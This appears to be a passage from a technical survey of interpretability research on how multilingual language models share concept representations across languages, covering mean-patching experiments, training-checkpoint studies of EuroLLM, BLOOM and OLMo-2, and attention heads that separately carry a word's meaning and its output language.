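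To score a definition, Dumas and colleagues used a separate multilingual model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They measured the similarity between the vector for the generated definition and the average vector for BabelNet's definitions of the concept. When they scored the ground-truth definition, they left it out of that average, since it would otherwise have been compared partly with itself. They also measured how similar each definition was to those of other concepts, which shows roughly what a low score looks like.

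The definitions Llama 2 7B wrote from patched vectors scored about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word directly. Averaging the vectors across languages gave slightly better results. Vectors from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors from definition prompts, which suggests that the model builds similar representations for both tasks. The researchers report the same trends for Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

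They also measured how well the patched models predicted BabelNet's own definitions. They gave this measure less weight because it distinguished the methods less clearly and depended more on wording than on meaning.

The experiment makes H2 harder to defend. A mechanism that maps German words to Chinese words can't produce an English description of a book, so H2 would need further mechanisms that define the German version of a concept in English, the Dutch version in English, and so on.

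But some averages in the experiment used words from only one language. For French definitions, the vectors from the translation prompts all came from English input words. The definition prompts are a better test for French, since their words were Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. For Chinese definitions, the translation prompts again included Chinese words.

### Could H2 survive averaging?

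H2 predicts a failure only if the representations in different languages interfere with each other. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors for BOOK in German and Spanish, and $a'$ and $b'$ those for LEMON. The squared distance between the two averages is

$$\left\lVert \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{a'+b'}{2} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{4}\Big( \lVert a-a' \rVert^2 + \lVert b-b' \rVert^2 + 2\,(a-a')\cdot(b-b') \Big).$$

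The last term compares how German distinguishes the two concepts with how Spanish does. In the earlier example of H2, the differences were (4, −4) and (−4, 4), so this term is −64. It cancels the other two, which are 32 each. If the two languages distinguish the concepts in unrelated directions, the term is zero and the averages remain distinct:

| How the languages distinguish BOOK from LEMON | Distance that remains with two languages | Distance that remains with five languages |
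|---|---|---|
| in the same direction, as in H1 | 100% | 100% |
| in directions at right angles | 71% | 45% |
| in directions that cancel | 0% | 0% |

An average can thus preserve a distinction without any shared representation. Coates and Bollegala (2018) did something similar in *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, averaging word vectors from collections that had no common coordinate system. *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning* (2022) explains that such an average can approximate placing the original vectors end to end, which keeps all their information, if the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The approximation is less reliable when they are not.

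This suggests a version of H2 that could pass the translation test. Suppose the model represents BOOK in a different direction for each of German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and has a separate mechanism for producing Chinese from each direction. The average of the five vectors contains each one at a fifth of its normal strength. If every mechanism responds in proportion to its input and their outputs add up, together they support 书 as strongly as one mechanism normally would.

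Averaging could even increase the support for 书. Llama 2 rescales a vector before a layer uses it, which can make up for some of the length lost in averaging. If the five vectors had nothing in common, rescaling would restore each to 45 per cent of its normal strength, and the five mechanisms together would support 书 about 2.2 times as strongly as one does alone. So the probability could rise after averaging even if H1 were false, although Dumas and colleagues claim that such a rise makes sense only under H1.

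This version of H2 is less plausible than H1, though averaging alone does not rule it out. It requires the model to run several translation mechanisms at once, even though the prompt's label and examples mark the input as French. It also requires the vectors for "Buch" and "libro" to be almost unrelated, but Wu and colleagues found that sentences with the same meaning have unusually similar vectors in the middle layers.

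Tolerance of noise could also reconcile H2 with the evidence. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually changed one internal vector into another after the first layer. The output barely changed within large regions, but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. The regions seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes models as robust to small changes in their vectors, but more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

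A German-to-Chinese mechanism might therefore treat the average as a slightly distorted German vector and translate it correctly. But the distortion could be large. If the five vectors differ only in their language parts, and those parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, the average lies 89 per cent of that length away from each original. Tolerance of distortion also explains only why averaging does no harm. It could explain the improvement over German only if another language dominated the average and worked better than German, and Chinese is an obvious candidate.

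A further control could test this by averaging one vector for BOOK with four vectors for unrelated concepts in the other languages. If the model still produced 书, its tolerance of noise could account for much of the original result. If the probability of 书 fell sharply, the five vectors for BOOK must have reinforced one another. As a related control, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones when patching between models trained separately on different languages. Dumas and colleagues report no comparable test for the average.

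### Partial sharing and English

Part of a concept's representation could also be shared between languages while the rest is specific to each. The vector would then have three parts:

$$z_{C^{\ell}} = s_C + r_{C,\ell} + z_{\ell}$$

Here $s_C$ is what all languages share about the concept, and $r_{C,\ell}$ is what language $\ell$ adds. For CAT in German, $r_{C,\ell}$ might reflect that "Kater" means a tomcat. Averaging over languages keeps $s_C$ intact and shrinks the $r_{C,\ell}$ terms if they are unrelated across languages.

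Suppose $s_C$ has length 3 and each $r_{C,\ell}$ has length 4, all at right angles to one another. Leaving out $z_{\ell}$, the shared part makes up $9/(9+16)$, or 36 per cent, of the squared length of a single vector. Averaging over five languages reduces the 16 to 3.2 and raises the shared part to 74 per cent, so the average is mostly shared even though each single vector is mostly specific to its language.

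Mean patching therefore can't show how much of the original representation was shared, because averaging removes much of what wasn't. The loss also wouldn't affect the score, since any accepted word for the concept counts as a success. A model could lose the difference between a cat and a tomcat and still score perfectly. Partial sharing fits the results well, including the improvement. It is also consistent with the main claim of H1, that some representation of the concept works across languages.

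The test also doesn't rule out that the model translates through English. If the model turned "Buch", "boek" and "книга" into similar internal representations of the English word "book", the average of those representations would still represent "book", and the model could translate that into Chinese. H2 describes separate links between all pairs of languages, so evidence against H2 is not evidence against translation through English.

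Körner and colleagues took a vector from a prompt in which EuroLLM copied an English word, and patched it into translation prompts. If the model worked through English words, this vector should have been an excellent source for every output language. It was the best source for English output early in training, but for Chinese or Russian output it did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse.

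This is slight evidence against an English intermediary. But the copying vector came from a single prompt and the average from at least 30, so the average may have done well only because it contained less noise. Copying a word may also depend less on its meaning than translating it does.

### Independence does not require right angles

Even if H1 is correct, the results don't show that $U$ and $U^{\perp}$ exist as described. The derivation for the average uses only addition, so $z_C$ remains in the average whatever angle it makes with the language parts.

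For example, let BOOK be (4, 0) and LEMON be (0, 4), and let the averaged language part be (1, 2), which is not at right angles to either. Adding it changes the scores to (5, 2) for BOOK and (1, 6) for LEMON, but a decoder that picks the larger entry still gets both right.

Concept and language can vary independently as long as their subspaces share only the zero vector. Every vector in the combined space then splits into a concept part and a language part in exactly one way, even if the subspaces meet at 30 degrees. Orthogonality is a stronger condition, and testing it would require estimating the subspaces and measuring the angle between them. Dumas and colleagues introduce the orthogonal split only as an example of how independence could work.

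They also allow that the separation may be less complete, and say that finer measurements are needed to find out how far a model can adapt a concept to a particular language and whether concept and language are entangled in subtler ways. They tested only very simple concepts, and none that belong mainly to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. In their earlier workshop version, they added that they had used only simple translation prompts and measured only the words for each concept, so the results did not support claims about multilingual text in general. They later added the definition experiment, which goes beyond single words but uses the same kind of picturable concept and an equally artificial prompt.

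## When in training do shared concept representations form, and what do errors reveal about them?

Most of the experiments so far used finished models, which cannot show how a shared representation formed. A model might learn CAT separately in each language and merge the versions later, or it might use one representation almost from the start. Körner and colleagues tested this by repeating mean patching on 26 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

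The study used EuroLLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. Its training covered 4 trillion tokens in two phases. In the first 90 per cent of training, half of the text was English and 77 per cent came from the web. The parallel data (texts paired with their translations) mostly paired English with another language. In the last 10 per cent, English fell to 32.5 per cent and web text to 46.6 per cent, while high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books rose from 9 to 34.4 per cent. The amount of parallel data stayed about the same, but it now included direct translations between languages other than English.

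Körner and colleagues chose languages with very different shares of this data:

| Share of training data | Languages |
|---|---|
| 50%, then 32.5% | English |
| about 6% each | Spanish, French |
| 3–4% | Mandarin Chinese |
| 2–3% each | Russian, Polish |
| about 1% each | Estonian, Finnish |
| none | Cantonese, Swahili, Welsh |

### Three patches and a baseline

Suppose the target prompt translates TRIUMPH from French into English, and the source concept is CURTAIN. A successful patch makes the model write "curtain". Körner and colleagues compared three kinds of patch with ordinary translation:

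| Condition | Where the vector for CURTAIN comes from | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| many languages | the average over 42 language pairs, without French or English | whether a concept taken from other languages can be expressed in English |
| English copying | one prompt in which the model repeats "curtain" | how well a purely English representation works |
| same pair | one prompt that translates "rideau" from French into English | what the patch itself costs when only the concept changes |
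| no patch | none: the model simply translates "rideau" | how well the model translates the word anyway |

English copying is the most informative control for testing when shared representations form. English dominates the training data, so the model should form good English representations early. If it learned separate representations first and merged them later, English copying should work earlier in training than the average over other languages.

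The output language was English, Russian or Chinese, and the researchers used the same 256 pairs of nouns for each combination of languages. When the output language was English, the results developed in nearly the same way over training if the patch started at another layer from 6 to 14 instead of layer 10. Patches that started at later layers did not reliably produce the source concept.

### How early do shared representations appear?

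EuroLLM could reliably repeat an English word by the second checkpoint, and early in training it also tended to copy words it should have translated. Even so, the average over many languages matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs from early on. English copying did better at first only when the output was English, and the average was not far behind. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific representations do not strongly precede shared ones.

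The first checkpoint limits this conclusion because EuroLLM had already trained on about 48 billion tokens by that point. That is only 1.2 per cent of its training, but separate representations could have formed and merged before then.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, studied this earlier period by training their own model of similar size. They trained it on 37 billion tokens in nine languages, fewer than EuroLLM had been trained on by its first checkpoint, and saved 200 checkpoints. They deliberately added no parallel data. Their test covered 100 concepts, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs as well as nouns, in all 72 ordered pairs of the nine languages.

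This model learned to copy first. After 9.5 billion tokens, it repeated words with 94.1 per cent accuracy. It also copied when it should have translated, and between about 7 and 15 billion tokens these errors made up as much as 56.3 per cent of its answers. At first it mostly copied words from the solved pairs, and later the word it was supposed to translate. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word, as when it turned the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into the French "irréparable". It did not translate any words that share no token with their translation until about 11 billion tokens. By the end of training its translation accuracy was 32.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the finished EuroLLM on the same test.

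The researchers then replaced the final model's middle layers (10 to 15, out of 24 layers numbered from 0) with those from earlier checkpoints, without any further training. The hybrid reached 90 per cent of the final model's accuracy with middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, and 98 per cent with middle layers from 25 billion tokens. The unmodified checkpoints from these points were less accurate than the hybrids, so the middle layers had developed before the layers around them could make full use of them.

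Körner, Matveev and colleagues take this as evidence that a shared representation forms early. The hybrids show that the middle layers were already compatible with the final outer layers, but not what the vectors contained. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine the vectors directly.

#### Apertus and OLMo-2

Körner and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on two larger models, with English as the only output language. One of them, Apertus 8B, was trained on text in 1,811 languages. Patching in the average over many languages already worked at its first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. However, that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, so it is even weaker evidence about the beginning of training than EuroLLM's first checkpoint.

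OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English collection that probably included some text in other languages by accident. Its first checkpoint came after only about 1 billion tokens. Patching from many languages worked in this model too, but its accuracy rose during training, and English copying generally worked better, especially early on. This looks more like what one would expect if English representations formed first. Körner and colleagues suggest that OLMo-2 aligned its languages late because its training data contained so little text in languages other than English.

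#### Evidence for a language-specific stage

The results for BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers also released checkpoints, partly conflict with those for EuroLLM. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) argue that a model first forms separate representations for each language and then merges them because its capacity is limited. They looked for "expert" neurons, whose activity predicts whether a sentence contains a given concept, such as EARTHQUAKE. For each of 200 concepts, they ranked the neurons separately in each language and compared the 500 best. The overlap between languages grew during training, mainly in the middle layers, until any two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons.

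They also tested how the neurons affect what the smallest BLOOM model writes. They used Spanish sentences to find the 500 neurons that best detected a concept, set them to the values they typically have when the concept is present, and had the model generate text without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about the concept mainly in Spanish, but after 400,000 steps it wrote about the concept mostly in English.

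So the neurons had stopped determining the language but still conveyed the concept. English was probably the model's default when the input didn't specify a language. Not every language went through the same stages, since neurons identified from Swahili sentences never led the model to write in Swahili.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also describes features from different languages merging in BLOOM, using a sparse autoencoder variant that finds features across several checkpoints. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had features for single languages, such as one for the main verb of an English sentence, and the features shared between languages were mostly for punctuation. Later, the single-language features merged into shared ones, and features for meanings appeared, including one for BOSS.

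These findings are compatible with EuroLLM's if the language-specific stage is short. BLOOM was in that stage at 6 billion tokens, and EuroLLM was first saved at 48 billion, so the stage would be easy to miss there, although training speeds differ between models. The methods also measure different things. Patching replaces the whole vector and can succeed if enough of it is shared. Riemenschneider and Frank count individual neurons, and found that most of the best ones still differed between languages at the end of training.

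### Training data, output languages and rare words

Without a patch, EuroLLM translated more accurately between languages with larger shares of the training data. Among languages absent from that data, it largely failed with Welsh and Swahili but did better with Cantonese, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

The input language mattered much less when the patch came from many languages. We would expect this if the model first converts a word into a shared representation, because the patch supplies that representation directly. But the input language still had some influence, and results fluctuated more between checkpoints for Swahili than for other input languages.

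The output language mattered more. Patching improved translation into English the most, into Chinese less, and into Russian least. Körner and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect how well each output language is aligned with the shared representation. The results for Russian and Chinese output support this explanation, since no patch did better than ordinary translation from English. A better representation of the concept therefore could not make up for the model's limited ability to express it in those languages. Grammar may explain part of the result for Russian, because whole-word scoring counts a noun with the wrong ending as an error.

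A language can share concept representations with other languages even if it makes up only a small part of the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) breaks the computation of specially trained models into interpretable features. Even when 90 per cent of the training text was English, the middle-layer features for content words formed groups common to all five languages. The features for English prepositions formed groups specific to English. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, so their results may not extend to prepositions.

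The tokenizer also affects how similar the representations become. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained models on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese, and varied only the tokenizer. One tokenizer covered 419 languages with 64,000 tokens, which left few for each language, while another covered only the five languages in the study. They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose vectors were closest to those of their true translations. In the first half of the layers, alignment was much higher with the five-language tokenizer. The difference appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion training tokens and lasted until training ended at 30 billion.

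Languages with little training data often also get few tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the effect of data share in EuroLLM could partly come from the tokenizer. However, better alignment did not make English text more useful for learning the other language. Changing the tokenizer altered this benefit by less than half a percentage point on average.

#### Frequent and rare words

Körner and colleagues examined word frequency only for English output, where their frequency estimates were most likely to match the training data. With patches from many languages, the model translated most of the most common words correctly early in training and only occasionally got them wrong later. It made more errors on rarer words and almost never translated some of them correctly. Frequency made far less difference without a patch. For French and Spanish input, patching produced more errors on the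 rarest words than ordinary translation did.

Averaging probably explains this. For a common word such as "water", the model has probably learned a good representation in every language in the average. For a word like "acetylcholine", the training data may include enough examples in French but hardly any in Estonian or Finnish. The average then combines good vectors with poor ones, while ordinary translation from French uses only the French word. Rare technical words also tend to look alike in French and English, which may help the model when the French spelling is in its input.

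A word's frequency is hard to separate from its other properties. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) reports that models aligned abstract concepts across languages better than physical ones. The abstract words were considerably more frequent, but they also had more dictionary senses, an average of 2.94 compared with 1.96 for the physical words. So the easily pictured nouns used in earlier experiments may not have been the easiest words to align.

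### Did parallel data cause the late improvement?

EuroLLM's ordinary translations improved in the second phase of training, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new parallel data, which linked these languages with one another as well as with English. They recommend such data to bring low-resource languages closer to the shared representation.

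The evidence for this is indirect, because the model also read less English and far more high-quality text at the same time. To isolate the effect of the parallel data, one would have to repeat the second phase with the same mixture but keep the parallel data centred on English.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026) ran a related, more controlled experiment in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*. They trained four English–Finnish models on 200 billion tokens each, with parallel data making up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent. By the end, all four had aligned the two languages about equally well. On a scale where 1 means the two languages' vectors match perfectly after a linear transformation, each model peaked at about 0.7. In one test, parallel data seemed to speed up alignment early in training, but the difference did not last.

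Alignment can apparently arise without training on translated sentences. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* reports that even models each trained on a single language develop similar geometry, and that the similarity increases with the amount of data. A single rotation, fitted on translated sentences, can map one model's vectors onto another's. Leino and Tiedemann also mention that ordinary web text may contain unlabelled translations.

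Parallel data might improve translation without making the underlying representations more similar. *OpenSeal* replaced the Southeast Asian half of its parallel data with unrelated text in the same languages. Scores fell from 31.12 to 22.03 for translation from English and from 38.04 to 23.19 for translation into English, but two tests of reasoning and inference showed no significant difference. Similarly, *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) found that placing each document next to its translation did not by itself consistently improve language understanding.

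These studies do not refute Körner and colleagues' explanation. Leino and Tiedemann used only two languages, so they could not compare English-centred parallel data with data that links many languages. But EuroLLM's late improvement may have been in turning concepts into words rather than in the shared representation itself.

### What the wrong answers have in common

Automatic scoring treats "dress" and "sheep" as equally wrong when the expected answer is "skirt". To see how close the errors were, Körner and colleagues had native speakers label the outputs of patches from many languages. The labels cover all the English and Chinese outputs, and the Russian outputs for 111 of the 256 concepts. A program marked the exact matches.

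| Label | Expected word | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| exact match | poverty | poverty |
| synonym | outlander | foreigner |
| different grammatical form | actor | actress |
| broader term | liquor | drink |
| narrower term | insect | honeybee |
| another member of the same category | skirt | dress |
| untranslated | culture | cultura |
| related idea | archer | arrow |
| wrong | aunt | sheep |

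They counted exact matches and synonyms as correct, and all other categories except the last as partly correct. Each answer received one label, the highest in the list that applied. As a check, three annotators labelled the same 120 English outputs, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Partly correct answers outnumbered wrong ones for every combination of languages. During training, the share of wrong answers fell or stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues conclude that the averaged vectors carry information about meaning and grammar before they are precise enough to produce the intended word. At that stage, a vector for SKIRT might represent a garment worn by women without distinguishing a skirt from a dress.

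The pattern of errors fits this account. Broader terms were more common than narrower ones, as one would expect if a vector has lost some of its detail. Words from the same category were also fairly common. Körner and colleagues think this may result from training on next-word prediction, because "skirt" and "dress" occur in similar sentences. In the second phase, exact matches increased while synonyms stayed about level, which may mean that the representations became more specific or that the model had learned which English word people use most often.

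"Partly correct" is a loose category, however. It includes "cultura", which has the right meaning in the wrong language, and "arrow", which is only associated with an archer. The "wrong" category would include both answers where the patch had no effect and the model translated the target concept as usual, and answers where the patch produced an unrelated word.

### From "avocado" to "attorney"

The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. When EuroLLM translated it into English without a patch, it output "avocado", but the dataset's answer was "attorney". When patched with the average over many languages, it output "attorney". The model was working from different information in each case, so the change does not necessarily mean it translated better.

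In ordinary translation, the model had only the French word "avocat", which can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and a few unrelated examples, so nothing indicated which meaning the researchers wanted. The patch contained no French. It averaged words for a lawyer from languages that have separate words for the two meanings, such as Spanish, which uses "abogado" for the lawyer and "aguacate" for the fruit. The average therefore clearly represented a lawyer. Patching also changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow", because a second meaning that exists in only one language has little effect on an average over many.

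Patching also changed how the model handled words that look the same in two languages but mean different things. Without a patch, EuroLLM copied the French words "tour" (tower) and "coin" (corner) into English unchanged. Patching led it to translate "tour" correctly as "tower".

The experiment's design makes this copying error less likely in the patched run. The word to be translated there names the target concept, for instance "rideau" for CURTAIN, so the model can't copy "tour" from that position. The patch supplies TOWER from words such as the Spanish "torre", which are mostly spelled differently from "tour". EuroLLM copied most early in training, so the patch's advantage over ordinary translation may have been greatest then. That makes comparing the two less reliable as evidence of early sharing.

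An improvement in accuracy can therefore have several sources. Over $N$ test cases,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{unpatched}} = \frac{g_{\text{sense}} + g_{\text{copy}} + g_{\text{other}} - l}{N}$$

Here $g_{\text{sense}}$ is the number of words that the patch corrects by selecting another meaning, $g_{\text{copy}}$ the number it corrects by preventing a copy, $g_{\text{other}}$ the number it corrects for any other reason, and $l$ the number it makes wrong. If these were 20, 10, 5 and 15 out of 256 words, to use invented figures, accuracy would rise by 7.8 percentage points, but only the five words in $g_{\text{other}}$ would be possible evidence that the model had become better at translating. Körner and colleagues give examples of the first two kinds of correction but don't report how many there were.

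### What this means for averaging

The examples from EuroLLM suggest why averaging over five languages worked better than German alone for Dumas and colleagues. The German "Feder" means both a feather and a metal spring, while Spanish, Russian and Chinese have separate words for the two. Adding those languages makes clear which object is meant, even if the model could already translate both meanings.

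This would also explain why averaging five German–Italian prompts did not help. All five ended in the same German word, so the average was as ambiguous as each prompt alone. Dumas and colleagues did not sort their results by ambiguity, and their picturable words may have fewer competing meanings than the nouns in Multi-SimLex, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from selecting the right sense.

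The basic result of mean patching does not depend on any improvement. When EuroLLM writes "attorney" after a patch, the concept must have come from the inserted vector, because the target prompt was about something else. Sense selection even relies on the vectors for "abogado" and its equivalents supporting the same answer. They could support it through a shared representation or, less plausibly, through separate translation mechanisms whose outputs add up.

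A fairer test of whether averaging improves translation would use only words with one common meaning and no misleading lookalike in the output language.

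## Which components carry meaning, and which carry language?

Patching a whole vector can show that it contains a concept, but not which parts of the network put it there or whether other parts handle the language. Several studies have therefore intervened on smaller components: attention heads, individual neurons, and features that researchers extract from a model's activations.

### What an attention head does

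A transformer layer has two stages. Attention heads first move information between positions in the text, and neurons then process the vector at each position separately. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights add up to one and depend on what the vectors contain. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. The head averages the vectors using these weights, extracts part of the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Leaving out a rescaling step, its output at position $i$ is

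$$a_i = O\,V \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\,h_k$$

where $A_{ik}$ is the weight on position $k$ and $h_k$ is the vector there. In Llama 2 7B, the matrix $V$ reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to 128, and $O$ expands it to 4,096 again. A head can therefore move only a small part of what a vector contains, and different heads can move different parts. One head could pass on the meaning of "Buch" and leave behind the fact that the word is German.

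### Two ways to copy a word

Some attention heads, called induction heads, help a model repeat text. Suppose "waxwing" appears in a text, split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" comes up again, an induction head attends to the "ax" that followed it the first time and makes "ax" more likely. Copying one token at a time is little help in translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the tokens of the two expressions don't correspond.

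Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe a second type, which they call concept induction heads. These copy the meaning of a whole word. The researchers call the older type token induction heads. To find the concept heads, they tested every head in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B as follows:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". On a new line, repeat the random tokens and add only "w". This is the clean prompt.
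2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing the first line with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
3. Run both prompts. Copy one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", from the clean run into the corrupted run.
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

The prompt already supplies "w", so a head that had copied only the next token would not help the model predict "ax". A head that does help must have carried more of the word. Its concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions:

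$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\big]$$

Here $l$ and $h$ are the layer and head, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of expressions, and $c_2$ is the second token of expression $c$. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the expression with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token. Random tokens have no joint meaning, so a model can copy them only one by one.

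Few heads scored highly on both measures. Concept heads were most common in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and appeared more often in late layers. The two types also attended to different tokens. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". The concept heads' attention to "ane" makes sense if the model assembles a word's meaning at its last token, as earlier research suggests.

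To test whether the heads were copying several tokens at once regardless of meaning, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random string. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real expressions.

However, individual heads had very small effects. The highest-scoring concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. The later experiments therefore intervened on groups of heads.

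#### What happens without them

To ablate a component means to remove its contribution. Feucht and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over 1,024 random documents, so the head no longer responded to the prompt. They then gave the model a list of ten words, followed by a second list that translated or copied the first, and had it supply the last item. For Llama 2 7B the results were:

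| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| copying random tokens | little change | fails |
| copying English words | little change | little change |
| translating into English | accuracy falls | little change |
| giving synonyms or antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. Removing 32 token heads made it paraphrase passages it would normally copy exactly. For example, it changed "in many cases" to "many times" in a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. Llama 3 likewise rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same effect. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person might read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

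The separation is weaker for single-token words, which token heads may also help translate. It also varies between models. Removing token heads from Pythia also harmed translation, and removing concept heads from OLMo-2 harmed the copying of random tokens. Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and the researchers suggest that its two types of head may not have fully separated.

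### Moving a word's meaning without its language

Ablation shows that translation depends on the concept heads, but it doesn't show what information they pass on. To find out, Feucht and colleagues repeated Dumas and colleagues' patching experiment with these heads alone. They copied the outputs of the top-ranked concept heads from a source prompt into a target prompt, at the last position and again for each new token, up to ten. In one example, the source prompt translated "niño" (child) from Spanish into Italian, and the target prompt translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The patched model wrote "孩子", the Chinese for "child".

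When Dumas and colleagues patched the whole vector at this position, the output language always moved with the concept. Patching only the concept heads moved the concept without the language. This effect was strongest with about 80 heads, or 8 per cent of the total. Ablating about that many heads also produced the clearest separation between translating and copying random tokens.

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained a reference word or was contained in one. But this should have little effect on whether an answer was scored as Chinese or Italian. The patch also worked in Llama 3 8B and for other combinations of languages, though it was less effective with a French-to-English source prompt and a German-to-Russian target prompt.

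To find what carries the output language, the researchers tested function vector heads, whose outputs make a model perform the task shown in a prompt's examples. They copied these heads' outputs from French–English prompts into 128 German–Russian prompts. The model then gave the right word for the target concept, but in English instead of Russian. Together, the two experiments show that either the meaning or the output language can be changed without changing the other.

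But the evidence for separate language heads is less general. The same patch from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. It worked when the new language was English, which these models tend to produce anyway, so the patch may have done more to remove the instruction to write Russian than to add one to write English. The two groups also overlap. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function vector head.

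Gandikota and colleagues found a similar division in a model that answers questions about images. They use the term "gaze heads" for the heads that read the relevant part of the image. They copied the outputs of these heads from one question into a second question with a different image and language. The model then named the shape in the first image in 82.0 per cent of cases, always in the language of the second question. Copying the outputs of 16 other heads, in layers 19 to 35, switched the answer to the first question's language in 95.3 per cent of cases, but never made the model name the first image's shape. When they copied the outputs of the same number of random heads, the shape and the language each changed in 0.0 per cent of cases.

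Like mean patching, these patches cannot rule out English as an intermediary. The difference is hard to tell with the gaze heads, for example, because their outputs always most favoured English or Chinese tokens, even when the question was in another language.

#### Athens − Greece + China

The formula for a head's output also shows what the head can read. The product $OV$ depends only on the model's parameters, so a researcher can apply it to any vector to extract what the head would have passed on. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added these products for the 80 top concept heads in Llama 2 7B:

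$$L = \sum_{(l,h) \in C_{80}} O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}$$

They call $L$ a concept lens. If it extracts meaning, it should remove details such as spelling that interfere with comparisons between words. They tested this with a classic type of analogy. If the difference between a capital and its country is roughly constant, then Athens − Greece + China should come out near Beijing:

$$L\,x_{\text{Athens}} - L\,x_{\text{Greece}} + L\,x_{\text{China}} \approx L\,x_{\text{Beijing}}$$

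Each $x$ is the vector at the last token of a name that follows a phrase such as "She travelled to". An answer counted as correct if the right word was the nearest of all the words in the task. Accuracy reached 80 per cent with the concept lens, compared with 47 per cent with the raw vectors. For capitals, the lens was as accurate as the model itself when the researchers gave the model five examples and asked it for the answer.

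A lens built from the token heads was better at spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token lens. Feucht and colleagues suggest this is because verb endings have more to do with grammar than with meaning.

The patching experiment showed that the concept heads' outputs are enough to change which concept the model expresses. The arithmetic shows that the information these heads read has a regular structure, which other information in the raw vector partly hides. This structure takes up only part of the available space, because accuracy held up when the researchers reduced the lens to its 256 most important directions out of 4,096.

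The main tests used English words, so they separate meaning from spelling more than from language. Many relations also did not form such regular patterns. Antonyms could not, because if possible − impossible equalled impossible − possible, the two words would have identical vectors. The method also failed on some simple tasks, and the word nearest to the computed vector was often one already in the question.

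The lens can also distinguish the senses of a word. "Cardinals" can refer to birds, churchmen or a sports team. When Feucht and colleagues applied the lens to the last token of "cardinals" in different contexts, it produced words related to the sense used in each. The concept heads therefore read information specific to a word's use in a sentence. A translator would need this information to choose between "attorney" and "avocado" for the French "avocat".

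### Heads for translating sentences

A word's meaning can pass through the heads in one step, but translating a sentence depends on many words and takes many steps. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) divided this task into writing in the right language and preserving the original meaning, and looked for heads that contribute to each.

Their prompts contained five example pairs and a new sentence, with no instruction and no language labels. The model had to infer both parts of the task from the examples. For English to French, they compared these versions:

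| Prompt | Answers in the examples | What the model can no longer infer |
|---|---|---|
| clean | correct French translations | – |
| corrupted language | correct translations into a mixture of other languages | that the answer should be in French |
| corrupted meaning | unrelated French sentences | that the answer should mean the same as the question |

They replaced one head's output in the corrupted run with its average over clean prompts. The head's importance is the resulting change in the log probability of the correct next token $y$:

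$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted, patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted})$$

A head with a large $\Delta$ under corrupted language is a language head, and one with a large $\Delta$ under corrupted meaning is a translation head.

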